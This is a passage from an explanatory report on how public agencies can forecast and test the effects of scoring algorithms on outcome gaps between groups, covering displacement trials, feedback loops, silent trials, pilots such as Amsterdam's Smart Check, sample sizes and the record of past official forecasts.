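| 1,200 | 68% and 52% | 1.3 | 64.8% and 55.2% | 1.2 |
| 400 | 24% and 16% | 1.5 | 21.6% and 18.4% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 6% and 4% | 1.5 | 5.4% and 4.6% | 1.2 |

As the office cuts places from 1,200 to 100, the difference between women's and men's chances of getting a place under strict ranking shrinks from 16 percentage points to 2, but women's relative advantage grows. An agency could therefore truthfully report either that the disparity had fallen or that it had risen. Moon and Guha prove that under strict ranking the relative disparity can grow without limit as resources shrink. If the office used finer risk bands and the top band held 90 women and 10 men, women would be nine times as likely as men to get one of 100 places.

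That result concerns who receives a place, and the gap in access can widen while the gap in outcomes narrows. With 400 places, strict ranking favors women for training more than weighted shares do, but it leaves a smaller gap in long-term unemployment (4.8 points against 5.3) because women start out worse off. If a service's budget may change, its projection should include both the access rates and the outcome gap for several numbers of places.

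### When help for one jobseeker costs another a job

Researchers cannot rerun a labour market to see how helping some jobseekers affects others, because employers do not publish how they rank applicants, the number of jobs is not fixed, and much of the competition comes from people the employment service has had no contact with. They have instead measured these spillovers by varying, from place to place, the share of jobseekers who get help.

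Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, tested whether a French programme that gave young, educated jobseekers intensive help from private agencies made it harder for others to find work. In each of 235 local labour markets, they randomly set the share of jobseekers who would be offered help at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, then randomly chose who got the offers. According to a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials, people with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job after eight months than people in the same area without an offer. But those without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a long-term job than jobseekers in areas where the programme did not operate.

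An ordinary trial within each area would have shown a gain of 2.5 points for jobseekers offered the programme. Compared with jobseekers in areas that had no programme, they gained only about 0.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In very competitive job markets, their neighbours without an offer did 7.7 points worse than jobseekers in areas with no programme. After a year, those offered the programme no longer had an advantage even over their neighbours.

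Only 35 per cent of the people with an offer enrolled. If those who did not enrol lost as much as neighbours without an offer, those who enrolled gained about 5 points. The programme could therefore have helped its participants while doing almost nothing for young jobseekers as a whole. The early gain came mostly from men, although nearly two thirds of the people in the trial were women. If displacement affected women in proportion to their numbers, the programme may have worsened their position relative to men, but the summary gives no displacement figures by sex.

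#### Advice that works until everyone has it

In Denmark the losers were different people. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of advice on the website that people on unemployment benefits must visit every week. Some jobseekers saw the number of vacancies in their chosen occupations, some saw suggestions for other occupations, and some saw both. The trial covered 92,098 people. No jobseekers received advice in ten municipalities, about 60 per cent did in 44 municipalities, and about 90 per cent did in another 44.

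Where fewer than half of the jobseekers in and around a municipality received advice, either kind raised recipients' hours and earnings by 8.5 to 9.5 per cent over the following year. In a summary for IZA World of Labor, the researchers give a more cautious figure of over 5 per cent. Where more than three quarters received advice, recipients did no better than the control group, while people without advice did not lose out and may have gained slightly. The applications suggest that recipients lost their advantage because those with similar profiles saw similar advice and competed with one another for the same jobs, which left other jobs to everyone else.

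An agency that had tried the advice on a tenth of its jobseekers would have forecast a sizeable gain from a national launch, but the launch would have produced almost none. The contrast with France also means that a forecaster cannot assume which people a spillover will harm.

The imaginary employment office shows how much this matters for an outcome gap. Its new rule was forecast to prevent 20 more cases of long-term unemployment than current practice. Suppose 10 of those 20 people take jobs that other jobseekers at the office would otherwise have got.

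| Who misses out on the 10 jobs | Women's long-term unemployment | Men's long-term unemployment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, as in the forecast | 44.4% | 39.6% | 4.8 points |
| Five women and five men | 44.9% | 40.1% | 4.8 points |
| Ten men | 44.4% | 40.6% | 3.8 points |
| Ten women | 45.4% | 39.6% | 5.8 points |

The course could work exactly as well as the records suggest and still widen the gap beyond today's 5.6 points if it leads to jobs that mostly women apply for. The office therefore needs to know which jobs its trainees move into and who else usually applies for them.

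### Feedback from one year to the next

Spillovers can also reach people who deal with the agency later, because the agency's current decisions produce the data it uses for later ones. In the earlier example of two districts where 5 per cent of benefit claims are wrong, inspectors made 300 checks in the first and 100 in the second, so they found three times as many wrong claims in the first. If the office divides each year's 400 checks in proportion to the previous year's findings, it will keep making 300 and 100. A forecast that people in the first district will face three times as many investigations will therefore be correct each year.

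Suppose instead that the districts really do differ slightly, and 6 per cent of claims in the second are wrong. The office gradually moves checks there and reaches an even split after about six years. The shift continues, and after 18 years the office makes about 90 per cent of its checks in the second district, although wrong claims are only a fifth more common there than in the first.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) analysed the same mechanism in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Their model represents past crimes in two neighbourhoods as balls of two colours in an urn. The police draw a ball, patrol the neighbourhood of that colour, and add another ball of the same colour if they discover a crime. If discoveries are even slightly more likely in one neighbourhood, it eventually receives almost all the patrols. Crimes that residents report themselves weaken the loop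 but do not remove it. The remedy is to give each discovery less weight in places the police visit more often. The benefits office can do this by dividing its findings by its checks, which gives the correct rates of 5 and 6 per cent in the first year.

#### Predictions that never settle

Retraining a model on new data does not always solve the problem. Suppose the education office publishes the previous year's acceptance rate at the popular school each year, and the number of applicants is proportional to the published rate. When the office publishes 100 per cent, 80 pupils apply for the 50 seats and 62.5 per cent get in. The next year it publishes 62.5 per cent, so 50 apply and all get in. The year after that it publishes 100 per cent again, and the rates alternate for as long as the office keeps updating them. A published rate of 79 per cent would prove accurate, because about 63 pupils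 would apply and 50 of them would get in.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give ε < γ/β as a condition under which repeated retraining is sure to settle. ε is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is how sharply the model's error rises as it moves away from the best fit, and β is how strongly a change in the data affects the slope of that error. For a single published number and squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is met if a one-point change in the number moves the outcome by less than one point. In the school example, a one-point change near 79 per cent moves the outcome by exactly one point. If 40 of the 80 pupils would apply regardless of what the office published, the response would be weaker, and the figures would go from 62.5 to 77, 71 and 73 per cent before settling at about 72.

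#### Loans that help now and harm later

Feedback can also change people's circumstances. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models how a bank's loans change borrowers' credit scores. In its simulations, repaying a loan adds 75 points and defaulting takes away 150, so a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs a chance of repayment of at least 80 per cent to break even, so its profitable loans tend to help the borrowers too.

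Consider 100 people from a disadvantaged group. Twenty have a 90 per cent chance of repaying a loan, 30 have a 70 per cent chance and 50 have a 50 per cent chance. The bank lends to the safest first.

| Loans | Average change in the group's credit score |
|---|---|
| 20, the bank's own choice | +10.5 |
| 50 | +12.75 |
| 60 | +9.0 |
| 90 | −2.25 |

If a fairness rule makes the bank lend to the same share of each group, the effect depends on how much it raises lending. Up to 56 loans, the group does at least as well as under the bank's own choice. Between 56 and 84, its average score still rises, but by less than under the bank's own choice. Beyond 84, its average score falls. Liu, Dean and colleagues show that both statistical parity and equal opportunity can help or harm a group, depending on the distribution of scores and the size of the gains and losses. An agency could make the same check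 wherever a failed attempt leaves a person worse off, for example if a jobseeker who drops out of a course loses some of her benefits.

### Simulations that explore and simulations that forecast

The urn and the lending model explore what could happen under stated assumptions. They show which quantities matter, such as the ratio between the harm of a default and the benefit of a repaid loan, and can provide counterexamples to the claim that equal lending rates always help. They cannot predict how large the outcome gap will be for a particular city or bank in five years. Moon and Guha's model is of the same kind, as are the simulations in *Fairness Is Not Static* by D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020). That paper simulates toy models of lending and college admissions over many rounds and finds that one-step analyses give an incomplete picture of long-term effects.

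A simulation meant as a forecast has to take its quantities from the agency's own data and be tested on a period that was not used to build it. The Swiss simulation of training programmes meets the first requirement but has not been tested on a later year. New York's match simulator has been tested on one. It reproduced 98.2 per cent of the 2024–25 match, whose rules and seat numbers it contains, but only 88.6 per cent of the next year's match. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the drop came from changes in the number of seats and gaps in the data on pupils from low-income families.

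They also recalculated the caps for the 15 programmes in the trial, using the later year's applications and the older simulator. The old and new caps were strongly correlated (0.945), but the typical cap changed by 48 pupils, compared with an average cap of 144. Four programmes' caps fell to zero because applications had risen so much that acceptance rates were below the target even without recommendations. If the city had sent recommendations at full scale using the old caps, it would have directed more pupils to programmes that could no longer offer them a near-certain place.

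## Trials before full launch

An agency can check parts of a projection before it puts a system into general use. The available trials, from least to most revealing, are a test on held-out records, a shadow run, a study in which staff judge past or invented cases, a limited pilot and a randomised staged rollout. The later trials matter because there is still little evidence on how public-sector AI systems behave in use, as *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes in its audit of a public employment agency.

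### Held-out records

To test a model on held-out records, the developer trains it on some past cases and compares its predictions for the rest with what happened to those people. This measures the model's accuracy and its errors for each group. If the agency also applies its planned decision rule to the held-out cases, it learns how many women and men the rule would have selected, and whether similar people had ever received the decisions the rule would make.

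Splitting past cases into training and test sets by date is better than splitting them at random, because a random split hides changes over time. Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*, did this with a model for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The model picks the 100 tenants facing eviction whom it rates most likely to need homelessness services within a year. For each test date, the researchers trained it only on earlier data. On average, 20 of the 100 tenants went on to use those services, compared with about 2 of every 100 chosen at random.

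Splitting records by date does not catch every fault. An early version of the model relied heavily on whether the county had recorded a tenant's age or filled in an estimate. The county's database added the real age when a tenant later used certain services, so the field contained information from the future. The held-out records had the same fault, so the researchers found it only by investigating how the county had collected the data.

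Testing the model on old cases does not show whether new cases will resemble them, whether their data will reach the model in the same form, or how officials or the public will respond.

### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the agency runs the model on live cases but hides the output from everyone who handles them. Hospitals often call this a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a Toronto children's hospital, where a model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery.

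On held-out records, the model had a 0.90 chance of ranking a random case that needed surgery above a random one that did not, a common measure of accuracy. In the first silent trial, on 523 kidneys scanned between August and December 2020, the figure was 0.50, no better than chance, and the model labelled every kidney as needing surgery. The new patients were younger, but adjusting for age barely helped. The main cause was a change in file format from JPEG to PNG, and converting the new images raised the figure to 0.85. The team then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 new kidneys, in which the figure reached 0.91.

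A shadow run can also compare the model's choices with current practice on the same people. In September 2022, the Allegheny researchers listed 100 tenants and left the county's rental aid programme to run as usual. Over the next year, 22 of them used homelessness services, although with so short a list the margin of error is about 14 to 31. Only 12 of the 100 received rental aid. Of the 22, 17 had neither asked for aid nor received any. The run confirmed that the model finds people whom the existing process misses, but it could not show whether aid would have kept them housed.

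An employment office would have to wait a year for outcomes like these, but within weeks it would learn what share of current jobseekers fits each profile and the allocation the system recommends for them.

Hiding the system's output makes a shadow run safe, but it also means nobody can react to that output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a shadow run in Britain's National Health Service and notes that this design removed any risk of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer too much. A projection based on such a run therefore misses a bias that would affect the real allocation. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical accuracy, but far fewer looked at how people would interact with the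 system.

### Staff judging past or invented cases

An agency can test how caseworkers use a score by giving them old or invented files and asking what they would decide. Each file goes to some caseworkers with the score and to others without it. The difference between their decisions gives an estimate of q, the share of cases in which the score replaces the old way of deciding. With invented files, the agency can also change only the client's sex or nationality and check whether caseworkers follow the score equally often.

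The exercise has to reproduce the shortage of places. In the imaginary employment office, the forecast depends on caseworkers moving 40 of the 400 training places from men to women. A caseworker who judges files one at a time can recommend training for everyone who seems suitable, so the study would not show whether she would make that trade. Giving her 50 files and 10 places would be better. The files should also be complete. In the Colorado child protection trial, scores seem to have changed what workers noticed in the rest of a report, and a study that used half-page summaries could not detect that effect.

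The exercise does not test whether staff behave the same way at work. In an exercise, no client objects, no manager counts overrides, and staff know that someone is studying them. The exercise also measures only their decisions, not the results.

### Limited pilots

A pilot is the first trial in which the system affects anyone. The agency uses the system for real decisions in one office or for a few months. It can observe how often staff follow the score under normal workloads, how many people accept an offer and how many complain. But it needs a comparison group to tell what would have happened without the system.

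Los Angeles County uses a model to find people at high risk of homelessness and offers them money and support. California Policy Lab's *New Report* compares 335 people who enrolled during a pilot phase in 2022 and 2023 with 1,285 who were eligible but did not enrol. People who answer the county's call and accept help may be better organised than those who don't, or in deeper trouble, so the difference in outcomes between the groups reflects both the programme's effect and who chose to join. The county then began a randomised trial, and County News reports that results are due in 2026.

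Allegheny County has also moved on to a pilot. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Data-Driven Models for Eviction Prevention* quotes an official as saying that many of the people who received assistance are still stably housed. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because in the shadow run 78 of the 100 people on the list did not use homelessness services within a year, and most of them had received no rental aid.

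### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check, went through several of these stages and still surprised its developers. The city began designing it in 2019 to select which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers had been making that choice, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Investigators can demand bank records and visit applicants at home without warning. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find real problems in a larger share of them.

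The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. It did not use sex, age or nationality. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed the system with the city's cooperation. It reported that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers in practice flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

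The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city judged fairness by the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the total number of people in that group. On this measure, the model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

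On another measure, Dutch applicants could have appeared worse off. In one set of results, this model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of Dutch applicants. But 40 per cent of its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33 per cent of its flags on non-Dutch applicants. Both are possible because a larger share of the non-Dutch applications in these data carried the "investigation worthy" label.

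To reduce the bias, the city reweighted the training data. A standard formula weights each combination of nationality and label by the number of cases expected if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Suppose the data contain 1,000 Western and 1,000 non-Western applicants, of whom 400 and 600 are labelled worth investigating. The expected number is 500 in each group, so Western cases with that label get a weight of 500 ÷ 400 = 1.25 and non-Western ones get 500 ÷ 600 = 0.83. For cases without the label, the two weights are swapped. Amsterdam's weights worked in the same direction.

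After reweighting, the difference by nationality almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

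The live pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse, or from April to July according to the register. It covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The pattern of wrong flags also changed.

| Who selected the applications | Sex more likely to get a wrong flag | Nationality more likely to get one |
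|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Women | Dutch |
| Original model, 2021–22 applications | Men, by 14% | Non-Dutch, by 30% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Men, about as before | Roughly equal |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Women, by 22% | Dutch |

In November 2023, the alderman responsible stopped the pilot, and the city went back to relying on caseworkers. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

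#### Possible causes

The training data explain part of the failure. The city flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. If half of the training cases but only 7 per cent of real applications deserved investigation, and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would correspond to about a 9 per cent chance that an application deserved investigation, so most of the people just above the cutoff would have done nothing wrong. Lighthouse also concludes that the cutoff was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it. A low cutoff can affect groups differently if one has more people with middling scores, but it does not readily explain why the nationality bias reversed.

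Reweighting may have contributed to the reversal. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) applied the standard formula to 3,000 simulated datasets. When a minority had the higher rate of real cases, reweighting made the model miss 6 percentage points more of the minority's real cases. About three quarters of the apparent gain in fairness came from this new harm, and overall accuracy barely changed. In Smart Check, the same mechanism would move flags from non-Western to Western applicants. But the city had not reweighted by sex, and the reweighted model had looked balanced by nationality on the 2021–22 applications, so something else must have differed in the pilot.

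The applicants may have changed. Nationality was not an input to the model, so the weights acted through features such as assets and addresses. If those features were linked to nationality differently in 2023, a correction that suited the earlier applicants would not have worked for the new ones. The Toronto team tested its repaired model on a second batch of new patients. The published accounts of Smart Check mention no such test between the repair and the pilot.

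The standard for calling a flag wrong may also have changed. Experts re-examined the earlier applications as an exercise, while investigators in the pilot were handling live cases. The wrong flags in the pilot fell on the same groups as caseworkers' wrong flags had, as might happen if staff contributed to the pattern in both.

Chance could account for some of the difference between women and men. Suppose the 1,600 applications came from 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 12.2 per cent of the women and 10 per cent of the men. A difference this large would arise about one time in six even if the model treated both sexes alike. The city would have needed about 3,200 people of each sex to detect it reliably. At the same ratio between the two rates, the difference would be statistically significant in a pilot of this size only if the model wrongly flagged at least 18 per cent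 of men. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate, but no pilot of 1,600 people could have established that it did not.

The city also had no comparison group. The Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but according to Lighthouse the model fully replaced the old selection process, so caseworkers made no independent judgements on the same applications. If many of that summer's applicants were women with unusual but correct paperwork, caseworkers might have wrongly flagged them as often as the model did. The city could have tested this by having a caseworker judge each application before anyone saw the model's label.

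The reversal by nationality therefore remains unexplained. Later analysis is also difficult because the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data.

Even a full explanation would cover only errors, not final outcomes. After the system flagged an application, one employee checked whether it deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third decided on the benefit. A wrong flag could be dismissed at the first check or lead to a home visit and weeks without money. To forecast the effect on women and men, the city would also have needed to know how often each group suffered delays, lost benefits or fell into debt.

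### Randomised staged rollouts

In a randomised staged rollout, the agency introduces the system in stages, in an order set by lottery. Half of its offices might start in January and the rest a year later. Comparing the outcome gap in the two halves over that year measures the combined effect of the scores, how staff use them and how clients respond. A recession would affect both halves, so it would not be mistaken for an effect of the system.

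The agency can randomise cases, caseworkers or offices. Randomising cases gives the most information for a given number of people, but a caseworker who sees scores for half of her clients may apply what she learns to the other half, and clients in both halves compete for the same courses. Randomising offices reduces these problems but leaves fewer units to compare. To measure whether helping some jobseekers takes jobs from others, the agency also has to help a larger share of jobseekers in some districts than in others, as the French and Danish trials did.

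Vajiac and colleagues propose a trial that separately measures how well the model identifies people at risk and how much aid helps them. The county would make one list with the model and another with its current process, then randomly give aid to some people on each. Comparing people without aid across the two lists shows which list finds those at greater risk. Comparing people with and without aid on the same list shows how much aid helps. The two results may conflict. County officials told Data-Smart City Solutions that families with children can often stay housed with financial help, while the people at highest risk are likely to need more than money.

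A rollout still can't show what happens when every office uses the system, or how people respond after several years.

### How many people a trial needs

A change in an outcome gap is hard to detect because it combines four estimated rates: those of women and men, each with and without the system. If all four are close to p and the four cells are equal in size, the number of people needed in each cell is

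n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × p × (1 − p) ÷ δ²

Here δ is the change in the gap that the agency wants to detect. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level and 0.84 to 80 per cent power, or an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of size δ if it is real. With long-term unemployment at 43 per cent, the numbers are as follows.

| Change in the gap | People in each cell | People in total |
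|---|---|---|
| 0.8 points | 120,000 | 480,000 |
| 2 points | 19,200 | 77,000 |
| 5 points | 3,100 | 12,300 |
| 10 points | 770 | 3,100 |

The imaginary office expects its new rule to narrow the gap by 0.8 points, from 5.6 to 4.8. A trial with all 2,000 of its jobseekers, 500 in each cell, could reliably detect only a change of about 12 points or more. Even if the forecast were exactly right, there would be a 43 per cent chance that the trial results showed a wider gap.

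A trial needs more people when one group is small. If one group is 10 per cent of jobseekers instead of half, detecting a 5-point change in the gap between groups takes about 34,000 people in total. Randomising whole offices usually increases the number needed too, because people in the same office share a local job market. Sharing a job market matters less when measuring a gap than an overall rate, because a factory closure that affects women and men equally doesn't change the gap between them.

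An agency that cannot recruit half a million people can test the parts of its forecast separately. Under the new rule, women's chance of a training place should rise from 20 to 24 per cent and men's should fall from 20 to 16. Detecting this 8-point change in the gap in access takes only about 780 people in each cell. The effect of the course is even easier to test. The office's records show a 15-point effect, but it would expect a 5-point effect if caseworkers had been picking the most motivated people. If it gives its 400 places to high-risk people by lottery and follows the 600 who miss out, it has enough people to distinguish between the two. The office can then use both experimental results as main inputs to the formula, though the final gap would still be a forecast.

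### The ethics and law of trials on claimants

When help is scarce, a lottery need not reduce the number of people who receive it. The imaginary office has 400 places for 1,000 high-risk people, so 600 will miss out however it chooses. A trial is harder to justify when it refuses help to people who would otherwise have received it. Vajiac and colleagues raise this problem with their own design, because some eligible tenants who applied for rental aid would end up in the control group.

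They suggest using accidents of timing instead. Some tenants call the helpline when money is available and others when it has run out. A Chicago study compared these callers and found that those who called when money was available were 76 per cent less likely to become homeless within six months. This method doesn't require anyone to withhold aid deliberately, but it covers only people who call, and the Allegheny model is meant to find people who don't.

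Trials of systems that select people for investigation may burden people who have done nothing wrong. In March 2022, Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, wrote that the Smart Check experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and didn't tell its elected council until the month the pilot was due to begin. A longer shadow run would have put no applicants at risk. Before any live trial, an agency should decide how many cases it needs and how large a difference between groups would make it stop.

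Consent is a weak basis for trials on claimants, just as it is for collecting their sensitive data. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 still requires developers to get informed consent for pre-market tests of most kinds of high-risk system on real people. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test may last six months and be extended once, by up to six more. A staged rollout of a finished product is ordinary use, so the agency's usual duties on data protection and equal treatment apply instead.

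Agencies have experimented on claimants before. From 2018 to 2021, Amsterdam gave welfare recipients one of three kinds of guidance under the national Participation Act, according to a factsheet from HvA, the city's university of applied sciences. Reviewers usually scrutinize shadow runs less than experiments. The British hospitals approved theirs as a service evaluation, and *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that American ethics boards can typically use a faster procedure. A shadow run at a benefits office still processes personal data, so the agency needs a legal basis for it.

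### Which assumptions each trial can check

An agency can check some assumptions only once the system is in general use, and only if it prepares to do so. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) describes a similar problem for companies that release changes to language-model systems based on offline tests. Once they stop running live experiments on those changes, they no longer collect the data that would show when the tests have stopped predicting real results. The paper proposes still testing a random share of the changes in live experiments. An agency can likewise keep deciding a small random share of cases without the score. In fraud checks, investigating a small random sample can also reveal errors among people the model would never select.

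| Assumption | Earliest check | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each recorded decision means one thing (consistency) | Held-out records | Someone has to read a sample of files |
| The recorded outcome is the one that matters | Held-out records | Needs a sample checked by hand |
| Similar people received the same decision before (overlap) | Held-out records | New programmes have no records |
| The model works on live data | Shadow run | Outcomes may take a year |
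| New cases have the same mix of profiles as old ones | Shadow run | Misses changes caused by the system |
| Officials follow the score as often as assumed | Staff study | A pilot is needed for real decisions |
| People accept the offers they get | Limited pilot | Rates may differ elsewhere |
| People apply and answer questions as before | Limited pilot | They have to know about the system |
| The records contain every reason that matters (unconfoundedness) | Randomised staged rollout | Needs a lottery for the help itself |
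| The label alone does not change outcomes | Randomised staged rollout | A lottery has to decide who gets the label |
| Help for one person does not harm another | Randomised staged rollout | The share helped has to vary by district |
| Decisions have the same effects as before (stable effects), at trial scale | Randomised staged rollout | Covers only the trial period |
| Effects stay the same when everyone is included | **After launch only** | Needs data from before and after |
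| Officials' use of the score does not drift | **After launch only** | Needs a log of scores and decisions |
| People do not learn to manipulate the score over time | **After launch only** | Needs outside data, such as surveys |
| The system does not change who registers later or distort its own training data (no feedback) | **After launch only** | Needs random checks or cases decided without the score |
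| The economy stays similar enough | **After launch only** | Needs a comparison group in the same months |

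## How accurate earlier official forecasts have been

Researchers have compared projected and actual effects for a few algorithms, such as Virginia's sentencing score, but there are too few of these comparisons to show how often the projections are accurate. Governments have forecast the effects of mines, pollution rules, taxes and school grants for decades, and that longer record gives some idea of how far to trust a forecast of who gains and who loses.

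How accurate a forecast looks depends on the comparison. In the imaginary employment office, women's long-term unemployment is 5.6 percentage points above men's. Suppose the office forecasts that a new rule will narrow the gap to 4.8 points, but it narrows only to 5.2. The forecast gap is only about 8 per cent too small. But the forecast improvement of 0.8 points is twice the real one, and a forecast of no change would have missed by the same 0.4 points.

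### Environmental predictions

Many governments require an environmental impact statement, which predicts a project's effects on its surroundings, before they approve a mine, dam or port. In 1991 R. C. Buckley published a review of 181 Australian statements and found that their predictions were less than 50 per cent accurate, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*. Such a figure can mean either that most predictions failed or that real effects typically differed from the predicted ones by a factor of more than two, depending on how an auditor measures accuracy.

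Few studies have checked whether impact predictions came true. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, an association of environmental professionals in Australia and New Zealand, refers to "a handful of studies" that have tried to verify them. Canadian Consulting Engineer quotes Joanne Treweek, who blames a lack of monitoring and says it makes ecological assessment "useless as a mechanism for environmental regulation".

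Auditors can score a prediction only if it is precise enough to be proved wrong and somebody later measures the result. A statement that a port "may affect" nearby seagrass fits almost any outcome, so auditors leave it out. They would have to leave out a rating of "medium risk" in an AI impact assessment for the same reason. If consultants give figures mainly where they feel confident, the predictions that auditors can score are better than the rest, and forecasts as a whole are less accurate than audits suggest.

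A sound forecast can also be counted as wrong because the agency acted on it. If a port authority is warned that dredging will smother the seagrass and puts up a silt barrier, the seagrass survives and the prediction is scored as an error. The same would happen to an employment office that forecast a wider gap between men and women and then reserved places for women. An auditor therefore has to know which plan the forecast assumed and whether the agency kept to it.

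### The costs of new regulations

Regulators often estimate what a rule will cost before they issue it. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared such estimates with later assessments for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The estimated total cost was too high for 12 of the rules and too low for 6. Later reviews have mostly found the same tendency to overestimate.

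Total cost is quantity times unit cost, such as tonnes of pollution removed times the cost per tonne. Many forecasts of total cost were too high because the rules removed less pollution than expected, which suggests that the forecast benefits were too high as well. Harrington and colleagues attribute these errors to uncertain baselines and to firms that did not fully comply. Where the forecast unit cost was too high, an important reason seems to have been unforeseen new technology, especially under rules that used economic incentives.

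An employment office's forecast similarly multiplies the number of people whose treatment changes by the effect on each person. Caseworkers who override the score are like firms that don't comply. The unforeseen technology has a parallel in Colorado, where child protection workers made better use of a risk score than its developers could have predicted from old cases.

Setting the baseline is difficult in both fields. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022), which discusses the American rule on mercury emissions, warns that some of the benefits expected from a rule may occur without it. Similarly, an agency would overstate its algorithm's benefits if it credited the algorithm with an improvement that caseworkers were already making.

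### Tax and benefit calculations

Finance ministries use microsimulation models to forecast who will gain and lose from a budget. The model takes a sample of real households, applies the current tax and benefit rules to each one, then applies the planned rules and compares the results. If child benefit rises by €20 a month for each child, a family with two children gains €480 a year. Ministries add up these gains and losses by income, region or family type to produce a distributional forecast.

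This calculation is reliable as long as the household data are right and people claim what they are due. But an error that hardly affects the total can badly distort the result for one group. Suppose that 20 of every 100 eligible families are recent immigrants, and that 10 of those 20 never claim while the other 90 families all do. A model that assumes every family claims overestimates total spending by 11 per cent and the immigrant families' gain by 100 per cent.

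Later income data provide only a rough check of a forecast, because wages, rents and employment have changed since it was made. A fairer test is to put the actual wages and employment rates into the old model and see whether the remaining error is small. This separates mistakes about the benefit rules from those about the economy.

Forecasting is harder when people change their behaviour because of the benefit. *How do ex ante simulations compare with ex post evaluations?* uses microsimulation to predict how cash grants would affect school enrolment and poverty in Mexico and Ecuador, and compares the predictions with experimental results. The grants in both countries were conditional, so a forecaster had to calculate how much money each family would receive and also estimate how many more parents would send their children to school. Some of the predictions matched the results well.

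### A school grant in Mexico

In 1997 Mexico began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. The average family received $55 a month, about a quarter of its income. To evaluate the programme, the government randomly assigned 320 villages to it and 186 to a control group.

Todd and Wolpin (2003; final version 2006), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, asked whether they could have predicted the results of a school grant without any data on families who received it. They used data from the control villages, and from the grant villages before payments began. Nobody there had ever received money for sending a child to school, so they used children's wages instead. A family gives up those wages when a child goes to school, and loses more where wages are higher. A grant reduces this loss much as lower wages would.

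In the model, each couple decides every year whether to have another child, and whether each of their children goes to school, works or stays at home. Todd and Wolpin first found the preferences that best explained the decisions families had made. They then added the grant to each family's budget and calculated what that family would do.

Predicted attendance was less than a percentage point above actual attendance for children aged 12 to 15 in the programme villages (74.9 against 74.4 per cent for girls, and 77.1 against 76.3 per cent for boys). The programme was predicted to raise girls' attendance in these villages by 10.1 points, and the experimental estimates of the rise ranged from 7.9 to 10.3 points.

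The model did worse on the difference between girls and boys. It predicted that the grant would help both about equally, but the experimental effect on boys was smaller and mostly not statistically significant. The predicted attendance rates could still match the actual ones because the model tended to put attendance without the grant a few points too low, which can offset an overestimated effect.

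Even this failure is uncertain. Todd and Wolpin studied only landless households. In the full sample, which includes families with land, the experiment's effect on boys was about as large as its effect on girls. The model may have been wrong about boys, or the experiment may have included too few landless boys to measure the effect on them accurately.

The model's largest errors were for a smaller group, children who had fallen behind but had finished sixth grade. It overestimated their attendance under the programme by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 points for boys, although the experiment did not measure the programme's effect on this group precisely. The model was also less accurate over longer periods. When the researchers started from each couple's circumstances at marriage, it underestimated the attendance of 12- to 15-year-olds without the grant by 6 to 10 points, compared with errors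 of 0 to 5 points for forecasts one year ahead.

### A forecast for Boston's schools

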